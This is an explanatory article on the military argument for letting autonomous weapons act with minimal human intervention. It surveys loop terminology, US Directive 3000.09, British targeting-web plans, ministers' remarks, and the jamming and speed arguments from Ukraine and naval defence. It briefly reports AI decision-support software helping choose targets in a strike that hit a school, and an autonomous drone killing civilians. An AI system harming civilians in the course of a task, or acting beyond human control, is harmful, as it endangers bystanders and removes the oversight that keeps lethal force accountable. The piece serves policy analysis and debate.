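# Minimising human intervention at the tactical edge: the military case for letting autonomous systems act as designed, and its risks

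## What the principle says and the terms it uses

The minimal-intervention principle is the view that once an armed force has designed, tested and deployed an autonomous system, people near the fighting should let it act as its designers intended and interfere as little as possible. Before deployment, people decide what the system may attack, in what area and for how long. The principle describes a tendency in military doctrine and defence writing, not a single codified rule, and the people who lean towards it do not all mean the same thing by it.

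Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, came close to stating the full principle in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Two of his seven proposed principles are relevant. Under one, a person starts a sequence of actions meant to end in lethal force, and the weapon may then finish it "without further human oversight", so long as it stays within limits of law, place and time that people have authorised. Under the other, that deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack already meets the standard of human judgement, and the need for closer supervision depends on the circumstances. Work offered these principles for the Pentagon to consider, and they are not US policy. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*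 (2023), which sets that policy, is vaguer and requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A British phrase, "autonomous by default, human by exception", is blunter, but it refers to a targeting network and not to a single weapon.

The tactical edge is the place and moment where forces meet the enemy, often with poor communications and seconds to decide. Writers use the phrase loosely. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, associates it with the lowest level of command, where cyberattacks and a contested radio spectrum favour local initiative over direction from a distant headquarters. "Edge" is also a computing term. Edge AI runs on a processor inside the drone or sensor rather than in a remote data centre. The two senses tend to apply to the same machine, because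 a weapon that carries its own processor can keep working when it loses radio contact. Whether to leave a weapon alone becomes a practical question only when it can do this.

### One engagement, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence of actions that leads to an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence or a kill chain. Armed forces divide it in different ways, and the British Ministry of Defence uses three stages, "Sense-Decide-Effect", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Dividing it into five stages (detect, identify, decide, strike, assess) makes it easier to see where a person can act.

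A loitering weapon flies to an area and searches it for something to attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed one called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to Work's CNAS paper, it could fly out as far as 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles.

In the detection step, the weapon's sensors pick up an object on the ground. A person has already limited this step by setting the search area and how long the search may last. If the weapon has a data link, someone can also watch what the sensors find and redirect the weapon.

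The software identifies an object by comparing its signature with a library of approved targets that people compiled, and the weapon does not attack without a match. If the weapon has a communications link, a person could also look at the picture and see that a supposed launcher is a fuel tanker.

The next decision is whether to attack this object now. A person may have to approve the attack, may have a few seconds to veto it, or may have no part in the decision.

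Until the weapon hits, someone can still call off the strike if the link works, the designers built in a way to abort, and enough time remains. A late override is a human decision to stop or change a single action just before it happens.

Last, somebody assesses the result. The assessment cannot undo the strike, but a commander can use it to order a second one, narrow the search box, or ground every weapon of the type. Another of Work's proposed principles requires commanders to act on evidence that a system is not behaving as expected, and to have any unintended attack on noncombatants investigated.

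A data link would have let people act during the middle steps, but it would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS because its leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. In a weapon without a link, people make almost all their decisions at the start, when they set the library, the box and the time limit and decide whether to launch. Such limits make up the operating envelope, meaning the targets, area, duration and conditions within which a system has permission to act and has passed its tests. The minimal-intervention principle relies mainly on this envelope.

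### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. SAGE, the network that directed American continental air defence from the late 1950s, began this way. It turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences could make an interception, and the operators gave the order.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Army's Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode of this kind for raids too large for its crew to handle one target at a time.

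When a human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time. One example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979. Once a crew had laid and activated it, the mine lay anchored to the ocean floor, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one, all without human input.

That last definition depends heavily on the words "in time". The CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser, scatters 40 small munitions called skeets, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle by itself within seconds. Work points out that keeping a human in the loop would require 40 people, one for each skeet. An officer could have a screen, a radio and full authority to call off the attack and still be out of the loop, because the skeets would strike before the officer could stop them.

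The Pentagon's directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS before the 2023 revision, noted that the directive had never used the phrase "human in the loop". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who guided that revision as a Pentagon official, complained that officials and world leaders still cited a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a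 weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Other bodies draw the boundary elsewhere. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, starts from a similar definition but focuses on what triggers the force. It classes a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the strike, so that the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit or when. The ICRC therefore counts mines and sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons. Work treats the CBU-105, a sensor-fused munition, as semi-autonomous because a person chooses which group of vehicles to attack. The US directive excludes mines, so the CAPTOR mine, about as independent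 a weapon as anyone has fielded, is not officially an autonomous weapon in the United States.

A claim about the safety record of "autonomous weapons" therefore depends on whose list the speaker is using. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says that no one can agree on what the term means. The American wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive.

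The same weapon can move between these arrangements within an hour. A Patriot crew can switch out of automatic mode and take back the decision to fire, which matters most when friendly aircraft are overhead. A lost link, meaning the loss of communication through jamming, distance or terrain, can make a weapon more autonomous without anyone choosing it at that moment. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly pick their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

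Designers decide what a system does when it loses communications. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required that a semi-autonomous system on an unmanned platform not select and engage new targets by itself in that case. The 2023 directive puts weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes under its rules for autonomous weapons. That seems sensible, because how operators intend to use a weapon in good conditions is a poor guide to how it will operate under heavy jamming.

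### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about minimal intervention often treat the following as one position:

1. People should not approve each action.
2. People should not be able to stop an action.
3. People should set the rules beforehand.

The principle requires that no one has to approve each shot, since a person who must do so is intervening constantly. It also requires that people set the weapon's rules beforehand, because otherwise nobody has decided what the weapon is for. It does not require that people be unable to stop the weapon. For example, a Patriot crew in automatic mode works under rules set beforehand and approves no individual interception, but can still halt the system.

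Supporters of the principle differ on this point. Work calls a blanket requirement for real-time supervision, with the power to deactivate the weapon in all instances, "neither realistic nor desirable". He fears that it would drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which do more damage to whatever lies around the target. He would still build in points of human observation "when feasible and valuable", and he says the ability of Patriot and the Navy's Aegis ship defence system to return quickly to human control is especially important near friendly aircraft.

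The Pentagon's directive more strongly favours keeping a way to stop autonomous systems. Its principles for military AI include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This still falls short of a late override, because a force that can ground every drone of a type may be unable to halt a shot that one of them is about to take.

A weapon with no stop button also differs from one whose crew has orders not to press it. An armed force could practise minimal intervention by fitting a stop button to every weapon and training crews to use it only in narrow circumstances. Evidence on how well crews judge when to step in would then matter a great deal. If a weapon has no stop button, the relevant evidence is about its envelope and testing.

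### The comparison with mission command

Armed forces already have a tradition of leaving subordinates alone, known as mission command, in which a commander states the intent and subordinates choose the means. NATO's definition includes the phrase "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* repeats a common explanation, that the generals adopted it because distances and speeds had become too great for central control. John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel and strategist, described the German version as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in carrying it out.

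Minimal intervention is similar in that the senior person does the important thinking before contact with the enemy and then accepts that interfering will do more harm than good. The reasons are also much the same: distance, speed and unreliable communications.

But a weapon cannot be party to a contract, because it cannot agree to anything. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to destroy a bridge to delay an enemy column, but arrives to find that the column has surrendered. The lieutenant would leave the bridge standing, or at least ask whether to destroy it. A weapon with that bridge in its target library would destroy it anyway. Boyd thought the German system worked because officers understood one another well enough to leave things unstated, whereas a machine has only what its engineers and users put into it.

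Engineers can supply a partial substitute for human intervention. Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must end it or get further input from an operator. This works for reasons to stop that someone foresaw and could define in terms a sensor can measure. A column's surrender is hard to foresee and hard to define in those terms.

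A less discussed weakness of the comparison is that mission command leaves the "how" to the subordinate, whereas a weapon receives its "how" in software, along with its target list and search area. This looks more like a very detailed order written in advance. Mission command also trusts the junior officer at the tactical edge with discretion, but under minimal intervention that officer is meant to use less of it. The Defence Horizon Journal article sides with the officer, arguing that commanders must stay able to question or override what the AI suggests, and that intent, "not merely" code, must guide the action. The article concedes that people also misread intent and break rules, so misalignment is first a problem between humans. That is a fair reply to anyone who compares the machine with an ideal lieutenant, but the machine still cannot ask about the purpose of its order.

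### Weapons that act and software that advises

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the decision to strike to a person. The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which runs Anthropic's Claude model. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* recounts how it helped to generate and prioritise targets in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. Britain's Asgard programme is another example. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop "digital decision-supporting capabilities" for it. Computer Weekly described the same work as "autonomous targeting systems", which shows how easily the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons blurs. The ICRC maintains the distinction and leaves decision-support systems out of its analysis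 of autonomous weapons.

If an autonomous air defence system misreads a radar signature, it will fire unless the envelope rules out the launch or a supervisor stops it within seconds. When a decision-support system ranks the wrong building first, by contrast, a person still has to accept the recommendation. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

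An experiment in which analysts approve bad recommendations with little scrutiny is thus evidence about the human check, but not direct evidence of how often a weapon misidentifies a ship. Likewise, a good record against incoming missiles, in a narrow range of conditions with few civilians nearby, is weak evidence about software that picks out buildings in a city. A finding can carry over if someone shows that the mechanism is the same, for example that a supervisor on the loop and an analyst at a desk both defer to a display that shows high confidence.

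Newer systems combine the two. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes the planned British network as a superstructure linking sensors, decision-makers and "effectors", the military word for whatever delivers the effect, often a weapon. In such a network, one engagement could begin with a ranked list on a screen and end with a drone choosing among several vehicles. Measuring the error rate of the list or the drone alone would not give the error rate of the whole engagement.

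## How far armed forces have adopted the principle

The phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception" comes from Ministry of Defence slides about the Digital Targeting Web, the planned British targeting network. The ministry released the slides under freedom of information law, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published them on 13 November 2026. No other official wording comes as close to the minimal-intervention principle. But appearing on a slide does not make the phrase policy, and it does not specify which tasks the machine would do by default.

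The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes for industry the problems the network has to solve. It covers software that would gather intelligence from satellites, drones and soldiers, merge it, control who may see which data, identify potential targets and present them to users. "By default" could describe a network that does all of this but leaves every strike to a person, or one that finds a target, chooses a weapon and fires unless somebody objects.

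POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes the web as decision support for human operators and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data on the rest passes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot them down. In the second, a ground radar picks up a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms its position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon nearby. The example ends before anyone gives an order to fire. Presumably somebody would, but "human by exception" would matter most at this step.

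The challenge book calls for both automation and human involvement. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", which means designing for machine speed, with rules written into the code and audit records that nobody can alter. Under human-machine teaming, however, it lists the requirement that "Humans need to remain in the loop", "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this makes the human the assistant. The intended meaning is probably that the AI should do the augmenting, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate its outputs and check them against the rules of engagement. The wording is still unfortunate, because the document tells contractors what to build.

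If operators validate every target, human involvement is the rule, not the exception. The slides therefore conflict with the challenge book if their phrase covers strikes, but not if it covers only moving and sorting data. Ministers have given the web aims that favour speed. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years, as Computer Weekly reported, and the officials in charge of the web want it to work at a pace that "overwhelms adversaries" by 2030, according to RUSI. Whatever the slides meant, those aims would create pressure to shorten or remove any step that waits for a person.

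### What Britain has built so far

The network is at an early stage. In a written answer to Parliament on 5 January 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard said the first elements, due that year, would digitise selected targeting processes (Pollard, 2026, *Military Intelligence*). The government has promised the network itself for 2027 and announced £1 billion to support it. POST notes that the Digital Backbone, a separate programme meant to carry the data, has run behind schedule.

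By November, RUSI saw significant progress in the concept and the technical integration, but also gaps. It recommended testing the network in exercises at realistic scale and striking a better balance between assurance and operational pace. Until such exercises take place, nobody can know how often operators would have to step in, or whether they would have time.

The Army's contribution, Asgard, is further along. Soldiers took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Asgard's January 2026 contracts cover software for the "Decide" part of the targeting cycle, not weapons that fire by themselves. The slides are therefore not evidence that British forces already fight this way.

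### What British policy requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's governing policy is *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022. It does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* carried a statement at the time from members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign, who welcomed the recognition that there is a line machines should not cross but complained that the policy lacked detail.

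The UK Ministry of Defence told Parliament, in an answer from 2022 or earlier, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it would ensure meaningful human involvement "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". Much depends on when that involvement has to happen, and the wording allows two readings. On a strict reading, people must be involved at every stage, including the moment of use. On a looser reading, which is close to the minimal-intervention principle, the engineer who compiles the target library and the officer who sets the search area supply much of the involvement, and the soldier at the tactical edge may have little left to do.

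Britain's promise not to build "fully autonomous" weapons has the same weakness. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government defined these as weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. A drone that picks its own targets after launch would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but Britain could field one and keep its promise if the ministry judged the human involvement appropriate to the context.

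POST summarises British policy as "meaningful human control". This is a stricter standard than "involvement", the ministry's own word, because a person can be involved in an attack without being able to control it. Readers could easily mistake the two phrases for the same commitment.

### What ministers have said

Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Riga in late May 2026 that he always says there must be a human in the loop. But he added that forces must be able to remove that person "when required", because adversaries would have no scruples about doing so. He pointed out that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, and he insisted that his views were consistent with government policy.

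Carns may well have been right, given how loosely the policy is worded. But he would let the machine decide only in exceptional circumstances, whereas in the approach described on the slides it decides by default and human intervention is the exception. A government could accept Carns's position without accepting the one on the slides, although constant jamming in a war might make the exceptional circumstances very common.

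The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. A senior British military official had warned in a London lecture the previous December that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict. Legal experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. However, Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told it that doing so could put significant pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

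By February 2026 the government had begun a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, saying they must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". That wording could cover how the forces test and license drones as well as who chooses the targets, so the review is weak evidence that ministers intended to drop the human-involvement rule.

Pollard kept to the established line in a written answer of 4 February, telling Parliament that AI in the targeting process "does not diminish the requirement for robust human judgement" (Pollard, 2026, *Defence*). He wrote that any system that supports targeting requires context-appropriate human involvement, and that nobody can delegate accountability for the use of force to a machine. He repeated the commitment in a later answer, reported by the UK Defence Journal and relayed in UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous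 weapons document*. In that answer he also listed possible benefits of autonomous weapons, such as less risk to personnel and the ability to operate where an enemy denies access, and confirmed that Britain had joined the consensus on drafting a UN instrument about how the law applies to them.

These answers leave open whether Carns's exception is acceptable. Pollard required human involvement appropriate to the context, and Carns was describing a context in which he thought the appropriate amount after launch might be none. Accountability does not resolve the question either, because a commander can be accountable for launching a weapon that nobody can stop afterwards.

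What Carns told a newspaper as a minister in May is a poor guide to what the current government will decide. Over the summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), the Ministry of Defence had three defence secretaries: John Healey, Dan Jarvis and Wes Streeting.

Britain's spending is a better guide to its ambition. According to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), the new Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use these systems.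 They also worry about Britain's dependence on American technology, and report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that an ally could use to turn off British systems.

The head of the Royal Air Force, Sir Harv Smyth, has since argued for giving machines the most dangerous tasks. In a Telegraph article of November 2026, summarised in Vesti.bg's *Следващият изтребител на Великобритания може да е последният пилотиран самолет на ВВС*, he adapted a Second World War maxim about spending steel rather than flesh, replacing steel with autonomy. He wrote that AI does not tire or black out in a tight turn, and that it would strengthen human judgement without replacing responsibility for military decisions. His argument supports taking people out of the cockpit, and it would hold even if a person on the ground approved every shot.

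### What the American directive means by judgement

US policy defines an autonomous weapon more precisely than British policy does, but its standard for human involvement is about as flexible. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The clause requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement. "Levels" is plural, so the amount of judgement can differ between a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town. The clause refers to judgement rather than control, and applies it to "the use of force", which is broader than an individual shot. A commander who studies the target area, the weapon's limits and the likely civilian presence before ordering a launch has exercised judgement over the use of force. The weapon may then select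 among the vehicles it finds. The directive does not require a human in the loop, because nothing in the clause obliges anyone to approve that selection.

In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, Watts called the standard ambiguous and "possibly elastic". This flexibility is useful because a fixed rule that a person must approve every engagement would outlaw Patriot's automatic mode. But programme managers cannot tell from the clause when human judgement has become too limited. For that they must rely largely on the directive's separate provisions on testing and review.

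The directive is also departmental policy, so the executive can rewrite it. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether any new text alters the human-judgement clause. The order itself is not evidence of a looser standard, since a revision could change the definitions without changing the clause.

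Congress could set a standard in law, which would be harder to change. A Senate committee took up provisions on autonomous weapons in 2026, but these bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass them and the president signs them.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The most significant American text for the minimal-intervention principle is the joint targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 and that Bloomberg has seen. It envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts the human on the loop. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI.

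The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop. If "actions" includes strikes, the two statements cannot both be true, because a person who monitors an action the AI has started did not approve it first.

Two explanations could reconcile them. The actions might be preparatory, such as sending a drone for a second look or moving a target up a list, with a person still approving the attack. Or officials might be using "in the loop" loosely, to mean that somebody takes part somewhere in the process, which would make the assurance much weaker than it sounds. The second explanation is plausible, given how often American officials have claimed a human-in-the-loop rule that their own directive does not contain.

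Doctrine guides how commanders and their staffs plan and fight, and shapes what they train for, but it does not clear a weapon for use. A new autonomous weapon still has to satisfy the directive. The sentence about AI initiating actions is therefore good evidence of where American planners expect targeting to go, but not of what any fielded system does now.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is even weaker evidence of whether armed forces have adopted the principle. Its approved mission is reportedly to build and sustain unmanned forces, and the reported wording does not mention human control. That omission should not be read as permission to remove human control, because a command that buys, maintains and crews drones would work under the same directive as everyone else. But the command would also be a large organisation whose success depends on fielding such systems.

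Opinion within the US forces varies. A Semafor report described an American push for fully autonomous weapons, but also quoted a senior special operations officer who warned that troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

### The texts compared

The table covers the main texts and statements. Only the two policies set a general standard for weapons, and neither requires a person to approve each strike.

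| Text or statement | Status | What it permits | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (UK, 2022) | Policy | AI in weapons, including weapons that select and attack targets | "Context-appropriate" involvement, with no fixed minimum |
| UK Ministry of Defence challenge book (March 2026) | Plan, addressed to industry | Automatic identification and presentation of targets | Operators stay in the loop and validate AI outputs |
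| Digital Targeting Web slides (published November 2026) | Internal planning material | Autonomy by default, for tasks the phrase does not specify | Involvement by exception |
| Carns (UK, May 2026) | Remark | Taking the human out of the loop "when required" | A human in the loop at other times |
| Pollard (UK, February 2026) | Ministerial answer restating policy | AI support throughout targeting | Context-appropriate involvement; people remain accountable |
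| Directive 3000.09 (US, 2023) | Policy, under orders for revision since June 2026 | Weapons that select and engage targets after activation | "Appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force |
| Joint targeting doctrine (US, April 2026) | Doctrine | AI that initiates actions | Monitoring, and caution about over-reliance |
| NSPM-11 (US, June 2026) | Presidential order | No new weapon by itself | The Secretary of War must update the directive |
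| Autonomous Warfare Command (US) | Planned organisation | Building and sustaining unmanned forces | Nothing in the reported mission |

The more permissive wording appears in the doctrine, the slides and the minister's remark, which all carry less authority than policy. This may mean the policies are about to change, or only that planners choose their words less cautiously than lawyers do. The British slides and the American doctrine still suggest that people in both defence establishments are planning for systems that act first and involve a human afterwards.

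### What forces use now

Practice in the field is less orderly than the documents suggest. According to POST, Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference, yet Carns has pointed to British missiles that find and strike targets by themselves after launch. Both statements can be true, because a person decides to fire the missile. Readers can therefore learn little from the label "lethal autonomous weapon" about what happens between launch and impact.

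American forces used AI as decision support to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. One strike hit a school, and human oversight reportedly failed to catch the error. The war is evidence that the United States relies heavily on software, but not that it has handed the decision to fire to a machine.

The clearest examples of the principle in use come from Ukraine. According to the Financial Times, Ukrainian forces fly the Saker Scout, a drone that uses computer vision to find and strike infantry and the 47 categories of military equipment in its preset target library. Russia is thought to use Lancet drones in a similar way, although the degree of human involvement is uncertain. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. According to Cole and Wilkinson, this was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with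 no human involvement.

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that jamming had confused the drones and they had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. By the time Carns gave his interview in Riga later that month, the accident had already intensified the argument among allies about whether to relax their rules.

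## The operational case: speed, jamming and numbers

The case for minimal intervention rests on four conditions that armed forces expect in a war: too little time to ask a person, no communications link for asking, more systems than people to run them, and an enemy who will not wait. Each condition supports a separate argument, so a commander could accept one argument and reject the rest.

Critics accept much of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. But in an April 2026 paper, it called the benefits of autonomy real and described lost communications as the strongest operational reason for taking people out of the immediate loop.

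### No time to ask

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a warship until the missile is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres only when it is within about 27 km. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 90 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it takes 27 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all that time deciding. Suppose they need 10 seconds to track and identify the missile, and want to destroy it at least 5 km from the ship with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

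| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ship | 90 s | 27 s |
| Time to reach a point 5 km out | 73 s | 22 s |
| After 10 s of tracking and identification | 63 s | 12 s |
| After 5 s for the interceptor's flight | 58 s | 7 s |

In seven seconds, an alert officer can press a button but has hardly any time to question what the display shows. If four fast missiles arrive together, the officer has less than two seconds for each.

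Navies dealt with this problem decades ago by letting machines fire. The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. It covers roughly the last 2 km, which the faster missile crosses in two seconds, so the crew's real decision is when to switch the gun to automatic. Aegis, which connects a ship's radar and computers to its missiles, gives the crew more choice, because they can either approve launches themselves or set rules in advance for the kinds of track the system may engage automatically. ARI counts both among the weapons that can select and engage targets "under defined conditions" without a person firing each shot, and calls this "a half-century-old reality".

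The defined conditions matter. Phalanx targets fast objects heading for the ship, and few civilian objects behave that way. There are usually few bystanders at sea. The crew are present and can switch the gun off, and they may die if it fails to fire. The older systems also follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why one fired. Machines still make mistakes in such settings, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. A drone searching for military trucks in a town has almost none of these advantages. Its targets look like civilian vehicles, people live around them, and usually nobody on its own side dies if it waits half a minute. Its software has probably learned from examples, and ARI warns that such software can fail unpredictably in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

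ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. In the example above, a crew would have just enough time to comply when facing one fast missile, but not two. Such a rule therefore needs the exemption ARI includes for time-critical defences. Commanders could also obtain waivers. In other cases, semi-autonomous operation would be the default and full autonomy the exception, which reverses the wording on the British slides.

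Supporters also use the shortage of time to argue for autonomy in attack. The argument is weaker there than in missile defence, because the attacker chooses the tempo of an air campaign, whereas the enemy decides when a missile arrives. According to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), some reports say American forces carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 48 seconds. The same paper mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds. Nobody could examine a target properly in 48 seconds, but analysts can check a fixed target such as a bunker weeks ahead, provided somebody makes sure the information is still current. RUSI attributes the scale of the American campaign to decades of accumulated data, and notes that Israel "banks" targets in databases before a conflict.

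Supporters would reply that speed is a relative advantage. In John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model American officers use, the side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. That is true, but removing human approval helps only if the approval is what slows the loop down. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach its target, a 30-second approval adds 2.5 per cent to that time. Those 30 seconds matter much more when the target is a rocket launcher that fires and drives off within a couple of minutes.

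### No link through which to ask

At the start of the war in Ukraine, pilots steered small attack drones by radio while watching video from the nose. Jamming disrupts the radio link by flooding the drone's frequencies with stronger signals. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, which is when the pilot has to steer most precisely.

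A drone can lose its link even without enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal as it descends. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, can lose its Starlink satellite connection when it dives steeply. Ukraine's own jammers also interfere with its drones, as the commander of its unmanned forces told CSIS. Even a working signal may lag by two or three seconds, in which time a vehicle at 50 km/h moves about 30 to 40 metres.

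The common remedy is a function called target lock. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which draws on a Business Insider interview, the pilot selects a target on the video and marks it for the guidance software. The software then follows it from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the same object. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact.

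Russia has taken much the same approach. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood attack drone that began in volunteers' workshops. Its operator designates a target and locks on, and the drone can finish the attack without a signal. Its software tracks a moving object by its contrast with the background, without recognising it as a tank or truck. This method needs little computing power and works well enough.

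Target lock gives a drone only modest autonomy. A person has chosen the target, so the American directive would treat the drone as semi-autonomous. But once the link fails, nobody can override it. If a car full of civilians pulls up beside the target in the last ten seconds, the pilot may not see it and could not intervene. Software that tracks a patch of contrast cannot detect that the situation has changed.

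#### How many drones, and how well they hit

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that its industry built that year, according to CSIS. By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones had target lock, according to Zhluktenko, who gave no count. Bondar reports that all mass-produced variants of Russia's Molniya drone have basic AI functions as standard. She cites Russian reporting of about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, against about 400 of the Lancet, a more expensive loitering munition. The launch figures show that the technology has moved well beyond trials, though not how many drones lost their link and finished the attack alone.

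Published hit rates differ, partly because they use different baselines. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Kirichenko (2025) gave his figures in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

| Who supplies the figure | Without autonomous guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, overall estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Front-line operators, speaking to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for the best pilots | No figure |
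| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% |

CSIS describes the gain in hit rate as a factor of three to four, but its own ranges imply a factor of between three and a half and eight. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the hit rate, so a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would cut that number from nearly seven to less than one and a half. For a highly skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, the same technology would cut the number from two and a half to about one and a third. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making an average pilot nearly as good as an expert. CSIS also found that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which supports this reading.

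None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and CSIS's sources included manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high hit rates. A "hit" can also mean a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A higher hit rate is still easy to believe, because a drone that keeps steering will hit more often than one that has lost its pilot. But hit rates only measure how often drones reach the object someone marked, not whether that person marked the right one, let alone whether a machine would have chosen well by itself.

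#### Other ways round jamming

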